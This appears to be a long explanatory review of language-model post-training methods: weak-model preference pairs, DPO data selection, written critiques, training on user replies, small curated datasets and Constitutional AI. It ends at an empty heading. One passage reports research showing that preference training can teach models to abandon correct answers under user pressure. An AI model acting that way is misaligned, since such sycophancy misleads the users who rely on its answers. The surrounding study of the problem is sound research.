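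The larger test used Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its original preference data came from strong models, with GPT-4o judging the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion. Instead of using a judge, they assumed that the larger model's answer was better, an assumption that matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time. Training on these pairs raised the SFT model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the original data and 57.5 for the Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers.

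The researchers then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average difference in quality grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but mostly until it matched that of the model being trained.

A proof in a simplified mathematical setting shows that training on preference pairs can improve a student model even if both teachers are worse than the student. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. The stronger teacher is closer to the truth, so the difference between the two teachers points in a useful direction. Both teachers also make errors, but in a model with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors.

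Developers have adopted the idea of pairing answers from models of different ability. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo reasoning model worse. The same kind of material helped when the team used it as the chosen side of 200,000 pairs, with answers from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B on the rejected side. The report also cites SmolLM3, a small open model, as an earlier case. For its ordinary chat model, the Olmo team added pairs ranked by an LLM judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

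### Evidence for the quality of the chosen answer

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) started from the same SFT model and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer in the pair while keeping the other fixed. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers and corrects for their length.

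On their larger dataset, of 41,633 prompts, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one. It rose from 25.8% to 36.5% when they always rejected the worst answer and improved the chosen one. Another experiment separated the quality of the chosen answer from the size of the gap between the two answers. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical.

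Much of this is compatible with delta learning. Both teams found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers helps little once the gap is large enough. Pan and colleagues may have worked with gaps past that point, although the two teams' quality scales differ too much to check. The benchmarks also explain part of the difference in their results. In the equal-gap comparisons, higher-quality chosen answers changed scores for general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions by only about 1 to 3 points, and most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks test those skills.

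There is a real conflict about the ceiling. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than the chosen answers. But in the Tülu experiment, the model that wrote the chosen answers scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the trained policy scored 36.1. Pan and colleagues' own theory allows for this. They show that if chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

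π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the probabilities with which an answer appears as chosen and as rejected. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the result is exactly the distribution of chosen answers, so their quality is a ceiling. If β is 0.1, the ratio goes to the tenth power. An answer that is 1.2 times as likely to appear as chosen than as rejected then gets a factor of about 6. This is probably why a preference for three headings over two could produce 81.

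The safest reading is that a preference pair needs a clear difference between its two answers and a chosen answer at least near the policy's level. Chosen answers above that level seem to help more with chat than with tasks that have a right answer.

### Why the worst answer isn't the best one to reject

A common way to build preference data, as in Swamy and colleagues' online DPO, is to pair the policy's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with its lowest-scoring one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that results from this method fluctuated or fell as they went from 5 sampled answers per prompt to 200, even though the score gap within each pair kept growing.

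To find out why, they picked seven answers from each set of 200: the lowest, the highest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, producing 84 policies. Training usually worked best when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean and the chosen answer was either the highest or two standard deviations above the mean. For one Llama model, such a pairing reached 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairing the answers one and two standard deviations above the mean left too small a gap and reached only 34.6%.

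The highest-lowest pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. Telling an excellent answer from the worst of 200 may be so easy that the policy learns little. Their rule is to choose the highest-scoring of all the answers drawn and reject the lowest-scoring of five picked at random. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected answer's exact position probably matters less than avoiding the extreme.

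This counts against the rule that a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers is always better. It is still consistent with the Olmo team's use of a very weak model for rejected answers, because those are a small model's typical answers, while the lowest-scoring of 200 answers is a rare failure of the policy itself.

### What else a pair teaches

The policy learns from every consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, including differences unrelated to quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weakness of using only two models, a larger one for the chosen answers and a smaller one for the rejected answers. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, then under the paper's formula, someone who looked only for bullet points could pick out the chosen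 answer 75% of the time. A bigger dataset doesn't help, because the added pairs have the same pattern.

In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model gained 4.8 points on average from pairs built with many models and an LLM judge. When the answers to the same prompts came from a single pair of models, its average score fell by 0.14 points. Drawing on nine models without a judge improved the results for three of four other policies, but they remained well below the results from the judged data. These findings are hard to reconcile with the Tülu result and with a similar gain that Geng and colleagues reported for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The teams used different students and different pairs of models, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

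Preference pairs can also teach habits worse than using bullet points, such as abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The team found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data, but Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on only the pairs from those two models gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. KTO and SimPO had much the same effect as DPO. Judged pairs from a large pool of models raised the rate much less, so Blank and colleagues suggest using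 such a pool, or checking that the models that write the chosen and rejected answers are about equally sycophantic.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the label. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, all written by one smaller model. Pairs that preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one raised the reasoning model's score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, but every other combination helped too, even preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Some of the gain might come from DPO training itself, although reversed pairs gave no gain in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Preferring a larger model's answers doesn't always help either. In one case reported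 in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), preferring a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family made a stronger student slightly worse.

### Falling probabilities and stale pairs

Critics point out that DPO can make good answers less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. In the worked pair, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a margin of 0.5, but −2 and −7 would give the same margin and loss. The chosen answer would then be only 14% as probable as it was before training, and the lost probability would have gone to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

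This does happen, and it is sometimes harmful. Of Geng and colleagues' 21 pairings, only two left the model worse than before training. Both used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for the chosen answers and another large model for the rejected ones, and the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that both sets of answers were much better than anything the model usually wrote, and that training therefore taught it to avoid good behaviour.

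Defenders of DPO can reply that a fall in the chosen answers' probability isn't always bad. If both answers in a pair are worse than the policy's usual ones, as in delta learning, a team should want both to become rarer. If the chosen answers are good, the team can add an SFT term for them to the loss, which penalises any fall in their probability. That term doesn't suit weak chosen answers, since SFT on such answers made models worse in the delta learning experiments.

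The other main objection is that fixed pairs become outdated as the policy changes, and online training generally beat offline training in the comparisons described earlier. One reply is to add some fresh answers without moving to fully online training. Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected answers came from the model they were training. With good chosen answers, a 10% share of these pairs raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. The mixture also lowered a measure of truthfulness by about 2 points. With poor chosen answers, the win rate rose by only about 2 points.

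A team can go further and draw new pairs from the policy after each round of training, as in the method that Xiao and colleagues studied. But the new answers need a judge, which in practice is often a reward model. That gives up much of the original simplicity, though the policy is still updated with a simple loss on pairs.

Others accept that the pairs help only for a limited time, and stop training on them early. The Olmo 3 team tuned the number of pairs because too much preference training made the model worse. They then used reinforcement learning, which improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

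## The case for written feedback

A preference pair records which of two answers a judge preferred, but not which of their many differences mattered to the judge. Advocates of written feedback think this is wasteful, because the judge usually knows the reason and a language model can process text. If a summary leaves out why two people quarrelled, the judge can point that out in one sentence, while it might take many comparisons to convey the same thing. The judge can also critique a single answer without needing a second one for comparison.

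The usual training losses require a choice or a score, so they can't use a written critique directly. Researchers have instead used critiques to produce better example answers, to train the model that grades answers, or to work out which words of an answer the policy should make less likely.

### Revising answers and imitating the revisions

An early version of the idea goes back to SFT. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, proposed these steps:

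1. A model writes an answer, and a person writes a critique of it.
2. The model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
3. A program keeps the revision whose meaning is closest to the critique.
4. SFT trains a model to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

Because the model doesn't see the critique in the last step, it has to learn to write the better answer without it. Picking the revision that most resembles the critique makes sense here because the critiques often described what the summary should contain. In one case, a Reddit user felt uneasy about spending Mother's Day with her boyfriend's parents. The critique said the summary should mention that the couple hadn't discussed a future together, and that she couldn't spend the day with her own mother. The chosen revision included both points.

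The researchers wrote critiques of InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts, drew 20 revisions of each summary, and fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. On 100 new posts, the fine-tuned model's summaries beat those by the people who wrote the posts 51% of the time. This result is the basis for the claim that 100 pieces of feedback brought GPT-3 to roughly human level. The rate was 35% for InstructGPT and 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The critiques therefore added about 7 points, but each figure has a standard error of 5 points, and one of the researchers did all the ranking.

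The gain from 100 critiques did not hold up in a larger study. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired 31 annotators to write critiques for 5,000 posts and tested on 698 others. The annotators also wrote new reference summaries, which raters preferred to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 revisions gave a win rate of 19.6% against these new references, the same as fine-tuning on 100 unrevised summaries. The model that had written the unrevised summaries did slightly better, at 22.5%.

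The team suspected that a difference in the critiques was part of the reason. In 2022 the researchers wrote the critiques themselves, following instructions to say how to improve the summary, while the hired annotators wrote whatever they thought most important. With the annotators' critiques, picking the revision closest to the critique worked no better than picking at random, so the team instead asked a language model whether each revision had incorporated the critique.

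With all 5,000 critiques, the win rate rose to 31.3%, compared with 27.3% for fine-tuning on unrevised summaries and 28.9% for fine-tuning on the annotators' own summaries. The annotators had also compared two summaries of each post. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for best-of-N with 64 summaries. A separate round of judging gave these results:

| Feedback used | Win rate against human summaries |
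|---|---|
| 5,000 critiques (fine-tuning on revisions) | 36.0% |
| 5,000 comparisons (best of 64) | 45.1% |
| Both | 50.8% |

The combination did best, which suggests that critiques and comparisons teach somewhat different things. Comparisons alone beat critiques alone, but some of that lead comes from extra computing, since best-of-64 generates 64 summaries for each one it returns.

### Training a grader on an expert's critiques

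In Scheurer and colleagues' method, each critique improves one answer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) instead uses critiques to train a grader, which can then score any number of new answers. The paper focuses on work that few people can judge well, such as planning alignment research. An expert might have time to assess a few thousand answers, but reinforcement learning can use a hundred thousand or more.

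Their method is a loop:

1. GRPO trains the policy against a stand-in grader, a language model about as strong as the policy, which writes an assessment and then gives a score out of 100.
2. Training stops when the policy over-optimizes, meaning that the expert's scores start to fall even though the stand-in's scores may still be rising.
3. The expert writes critiques of the policy's current answers and scores them.
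4. The team uses the critiques to update the grader, and training resumes.

They tried updating the grader both by rewriting its prompt and by fine-tuning it. In the prompting version, the expert graded 100 new answers after every 50 training steps, and training continued unless the average grade had clearly dropped. Fine-tuned graders were harder to over-optimize, so the team simply updated them every few hundred steps.

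In every experiment, a stronger language model acted as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued 1,000-word stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Claude Opus 4.5 critiqued Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for the first experiment to run for an alignment research proposal.

Ye and Benton report their results as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (S_method − S_start) / (S_max − S_start)

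Each S is an average score from the expert. S_start is the policy's score before training, S_method is its score after training with the method under test, and S_max is its score after training directly on the expert's own scores for around 100,000 answers. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 80% of the gap for stories means gaining about 31 points. The expert's score serves as the ground truth, so 100% means only that the expert scored the policy as highly after training with the method under test as after direct training.

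| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Stand-in with rubrics written from critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Stand-in fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Stand-in fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

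To write the rubrics, the expert model read ten answers with both graders' assessments and produced detailed marking instructions for the stand-in. The team generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and kept the three whose grades agreed best with the expert's. It used most of the expert's samples to choose rubrics and check for over-optimization. Performance hardly improved after the first update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Putting a few of the expert's full assessments in a single grading prompt mostly worked even worse.

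Fine-tuning worked much better but needed a large first batch of critiques. A small number of critiques made the story grader agree less with the expert, and agreement improved only with more data. The lightest version began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 in each round. The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert samples, which Ye and Benton describe as 50 times fewer than direct training. That implies about 150,000 samples for direct training, so 20 times fewer would still be about 7,500.

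Ye and Benton saved the story grader after each round and used each saved version to train a new policy from scratch. Training with the graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's answers, did not.

To compare graders without a full training run, the researchers checked whether their advantages correlated with the expert's on answers to the same prompt. If a small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the expert's average score should change by about

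η · E[ R_expert(x, y) · A_grader(x, y) ]

where η is the size of the step. The expert's score should therefore rise whenever this average is positive. In practice the estimate was too optimistic, and the expert's score sometimes fell when the correlation was positive. One possible reason is that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture.

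### How much the words add

The savings in the table are relative to direct training, in which the expert scores every answer. Any usable reward model would save samples by that standard, even one trained on scores alone, so the main evidence that critiques matter is an ablation, a test that removes one component. On the story task, Ye and Benton trained a grader to predict the expert's score directly, without the critiques, using as much data as in their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimized against this grader within 200 steps in every round. In another test, graders that learned from the critiques alone did as well as graders that learned from both critiques and scores.

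The comparison with the scores-only grader does not fully isolate the effect of written feedback, because this grader also lost the ability to reason before giving a score. The story runs had no KL penalty, and adding one might have slowed over-optimization. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and tested the scores-only grader only on stories.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* offers a cleaner test, because its judges reason whether or not they learn from critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges that write an assessment of two answers and then choose one. Reinforcement learning normally rewards such a judge for a correct choice, but a judge can be right half the time by guessing, so training also rewards a lot of bad reasoning. The researchers assessed the judges' reasoning by its similarity to human critiques. They found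 flawed reasoning behind 26% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model, and 44% of those by a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

They therefore added a bonus for giving the same reasons as a person. A wrong choice earns 0, and a correct one earns 1 plus the bonus if the main points match well enough. The match is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the judge's points that the person also made) with recall R (the share of the person's points that the judge found):

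F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the person made three main points and the judge made four, with two in common. Then P is 0.5, R is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and earns the bonus. If the judge had made six points and matched only two, F1 would be 0.44 and there would be no bonus. A judge therefore can't earn the bonus just by listing as many faults as possible.

Only part of the training data came with human critiques. Giving the bonus only on that part worked worse than giving no bonus, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent rewards. They trained another model to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs and kept updating it as the judge changed.

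The 7-billion-parameter judge did better with the bonus on all seven benchmarks. Its average rose from 61.6% to 63.4% when calculated from the individual scores, although Wang and colleagues report the second figure as 64.8%. The difference was larger when they used the judges to train policies. According to four LLM judges, the policy trained with the bonus-trained judge won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter. Its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 points depending on the LLM judge. With the bonus, each training step for the 7-billion-parameter judge took 26% longer.

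### Learning from what users write next

Users often write critiques without being asked. Someone who asks for a yes-or-no answer and gets a full sentence may reply that they wanted only "yes" or "no". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on such replies without asking it to write a revision.

They run the model on the same answer twice, once with the original conversation x and once with the user's next message o added to the prompt. For each token y_i of the answer, they compute an advantage:

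A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

Suppose the model gives a comma after "yes" a probability of 60%, but only 6% when the complaint is added to its input. The comma's advantage is log(0.06/0.6), or −2.3, so training makes a comma less likely there. The probability of "yes" may stay the same, so the update can target the part of the answer that annoyed the user. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. Under idealised assumptions about users, an answer's advantages sum to the user's hidden score for it, minus a normalising term.

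Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 13.7% to 16.2% on a creative writing test. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Two Olmo models gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, its gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 2.6 to 1.4 points, and it did slightly worse on the hard prompts.

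The gains didn't come from imitating the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 answers in the conversations. SFT on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. Another Qwen model both simulated the user and judged the answers, so real users may be harder to satisfy.

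One user's feedback may not apply to others. According to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, only about 48% of the complaints in a set of real conversations were relevant to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a personal requirement rather than pointing out a fault in the recipe. Users may also encourage flattery or unsafe answers, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good influences from bad ones.

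### Can models act on criticism?

All these methods need a model that can use a critique, and early models were bad at this. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.7%, and smaller ones about 1%.

Models from early 2025 were much better at correcting their errors after feedback but still left many uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing it. Scores rose quickly for two to four attempts, then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below what the researchers estimated they could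 reach by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to apply good feedback.

The same experiments support written feedback. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when given explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when told only that its answer was wrong. Some of this gain must come from the critic's knowledge of the solution, which a person giving feedback may not have.

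By 2026, fairly small models could make good use of a critique, so results from 2022 are a poor guide to which models can learn from critiques now. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal* planted errors in good answers and asked other models to improve them. Qwen3-8B fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without it, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without. The weaker model gained more from feedback but still left more errors in place. With complaints from real users, Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without, although these figures are rougher because the automatic check often disagreed with human annotators.

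Tayal and colleagues warn that training on full critiques may teach a model to follow them even when they are wrong. A team using this method should probably include some mistaken critiques in the training data, with the original answer as the correct response.

### What a critique costs

Sample counts don't account for the extra time that critiques take. In the 2023 summarisation study, annotators averaged 61.5 seconds per comparison and 182.5 seconds per critique, so a critique saves annotation time only if it replaces more than about three comparisons.

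For example, suppose a team can reach the quality it wants with 3,000 comparisons. Assume that these times hold, that every minute of rater time costs the same, and that computing costs are equal. The comparisons take 3,075 minutes, enough time to write 1,011 critiques. If 500 critiques achieve the same quality, they take 1,521 minutes and halve the rater cost. If the team needs 1,500 critiques, it uses half as many samples but 48% more rater time.

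By this measure, critiques did badly in the study. At those speeds, 5,000 critiques would take about 253 hours and 5,000 comparisons about 85, yet the comparisons gave the higher win rate. Writing an ideal summary took only 13 seconds longer than writing a critique, and fine-tuning on either gave similar results, so for short texts raters might as well write the answer themselves.

When answers are long, a written critique can take less time than a comparison, which requires reading two answers. Suppose an expert needs 10 minutes to read a research plan, one minute to choose between two plans and 8 minutes to write a critique. A comparison then takes 21 minutes and a critique 18, so the critique is a better use of the expert's time even if it's no more informative. Still, at 18 minutes each, the roughly 7,500 critiques in Ye and Benton's lightest story run would take 2,250 hours, more than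 a year of full-time work for one person. That gives a team a strong reason to have another model write the critiques.

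## The case for approaches that need few or no human preferences

If a model can write the critiques, people may not need to judge many answers. Researchers have tried three substitutes for human preferences: a small set of very good example answers, written principles that a model applies, and automatic checks, such as comparison with a known answer or a marking scheme. People still have to choose the examples, write the principles and design the checks, but this can take much less work than labelling tens of thousands of pairs of answers.

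### A thousand good examples

The original complaint against SFT was that an example shows only one of many acceptable answers. This may not matter if the model can already write good answers and only has to learn that people want them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

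To test this, they collected 1,000 prompts with answers. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for creative writing, and they wrote 200 themselves. From Stack Exchange they took popular questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10, and dropped answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They then trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this data with SFT, without any comparisons or reinforcement learning.

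Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. This was impressive in 2023, but DaVinci003 came from a different pretrained model, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT beats RLHF when both start from the same one.

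Smaller experiments suggested that quality and variety mattered more than quantity. With a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average grade an LLM judge gave the model's replies by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples made no clear difference. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

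LIMA's method replaces raters with careful editors, but still needs some human judgement of the model's answers. The answers kept improving after the model had started to do worse on the usual test, which is predicting unseen example answers. The team therefore chose a version of the model by hand, using 50 extra prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models. Trained on only 13 examples of refusing a harmful request, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Preference learning has an advantage here because it can use the model's own bad answers as examples of what to avoid.

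### How the claim has held up

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis with more data in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* and found that it held up well for style but poorly for reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the largest number of examples used.

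They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples. It solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 46.5% for the same model trained on 1,000 worked solutions. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it still preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts. Even so, the mathematics result casts doubt on using preference tests as the only evidence for the hypothesis.

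*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found a similar division by changing only a model's output layer. This made a pretrained model about as safe and non-toxic as its aligned version, but not as good at mathematics or at avoiding common falsehoods.

Supporters have replied with results from small datasets on harder tasks. *LIMI* (2025) reports that a model trained on 78 curated examples scored 73.5% on a benchmark of multi-step work with tools, the kind of work the examples showed, while one trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. The two datasets differ in much more than size, so this is better evidence for careful selection than for using few examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that 1,000 examples were enough to match an early OpenAI reasoning model, and concludes that later training can't bring out an ability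 that pretraining didn't provide.

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that can be measured. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, the complexity is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

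The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked.

Some of the programs were remarkably short. Pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, but a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score before the developers' own post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), but little more than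 one kilobyte afterwards. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of that drop.

This answers the critics by making the hypothesis more modest. The claim is now that a short program is enough to reach much of the performance, which leaves open how much more a larger dataset can add. Finding that program may still take many labelled examples, because the measure ignores the work of finding it. A team might need thousands of examples to discover which few make the best prompt. On current evidence, a few hundred good examples can teach a strong model a style, and perhaps bring out much of what it can already do, but the claim that later training adds nothing else is too strong.

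### Written principles in place of raters

Good examples still need skilled writers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, instead had a model produce both the examples and the preferences under a written list of principles. Suppose a student asks for an excuse for a late assignment, and the model suggests inventing an illness. The method then works as follows:

1. The model criticises its answer under one of the principles, for example by identifying how the answer could be harmful. It might point out that the student would be lying and could be caught.
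2. The model rewrites the answer, perhaps as an honest request for more time.
3. SFT trains the model on many such rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the better one in each pair under a principle drawn from the list.
5. Those choices replace human comparisons in the usual RLHF pipeline.

The last two steps are known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Answers were more harmless when the model wrote a critique before revising than when it revised directly. Crowd workers rated the final models at least as harmless as models trained on human judgements of harm. But the method replaced human labels only for harmlessness. It started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and people wrote the principles.

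*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased.

The difference matters because collecting more labels reduces only random error. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. A model that misapplies a principle makes the same mistake on every similar prompt, and training on its labels teaches that mistake efficiently. The same review cites findings that RLAIF sometimes made answers less correct, and that some of its gains may have come from using a stronger model as the critic.

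Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and lists several of those models among its authors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make bioweapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank answers.

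Generated data can also take forms other than chat. In experiments described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic trained a base model on machine-written stories, imitation web documents and texts about who Claude is, then on a small set of chat transcripts to get it used to conversation. It isn't clear how durable such training is. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment from supervised fine-tuning survives later reinforcement learning aimed at improving ability.

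Principles are easy to inspect and revise, while changing what a model learns from comparisons may mean collecting new ones. Comparisons are still useful where people know what they like but can't state a rule for it, and for finding out whether people like the responses of a model trained on principles.

### Principles that experts turn into data

When a model can't be trusted to apply the principles, experts can do it. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts in three teams wrote questions, read three models' answers side by side, and marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one answer was unacceptable, they kept the question and supplied a good answer by writing one, editing a model's or adapting other sources.

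This gave 2,782 examples for SFT. The rejected answers also gave 5,386 preference pairs, which took almost no extra work because the experts had already marked them. The researchers mixed both sets into a general training recipe for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the new examples were only about 0.1% of the SFT data. They compared a baseline without the new data, a version with the new SFT examples, and a version with both the new examples and the pairs. All three also had the recipe's ordinary DPO stage.

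The three team leads judged the answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the version with the new SFT examples in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%, with ties or two failures in the rest. Each team had written 50 of the questions, and the results depended heavily on whose they were:

| Judge | Wins for new SFT data, own team's questions | Wins, other teams' questions |
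|---|---|---|
| Team 1's lead | 64% | 21% |
| Team 2's lead | 44% | 65% |
| Team 3's lead | 62% | 60% |

Team 1's figures probably reflect how much the new data helped on its questions, rather than favouritism. The other two leads preferred the new model on those questions even more often than Team 1's lead did, 94% and 82% of the time.

Adding the preference pairs made little difference. The judges preferred the version with pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the version without them in 20.9%, but the difference was not significant when the researchers counted each question once (p = 0.166). Only Team 2's lead found a significant advantage for the pairs. Team 1's lead found almost none, and Team 3's lead found one too small to be conclusive.

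This is weak evidence against preference learning in general. Experts had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, so after SFT the pairs mostly added examples of what to avoid. The general DPO stage may already have taught some of that. The size of the main gain is also uncertain, because the new models' answers were more than twice as long as the baseline's, longer answers tended to win, and the judges agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

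### Learning from examples and preferences together

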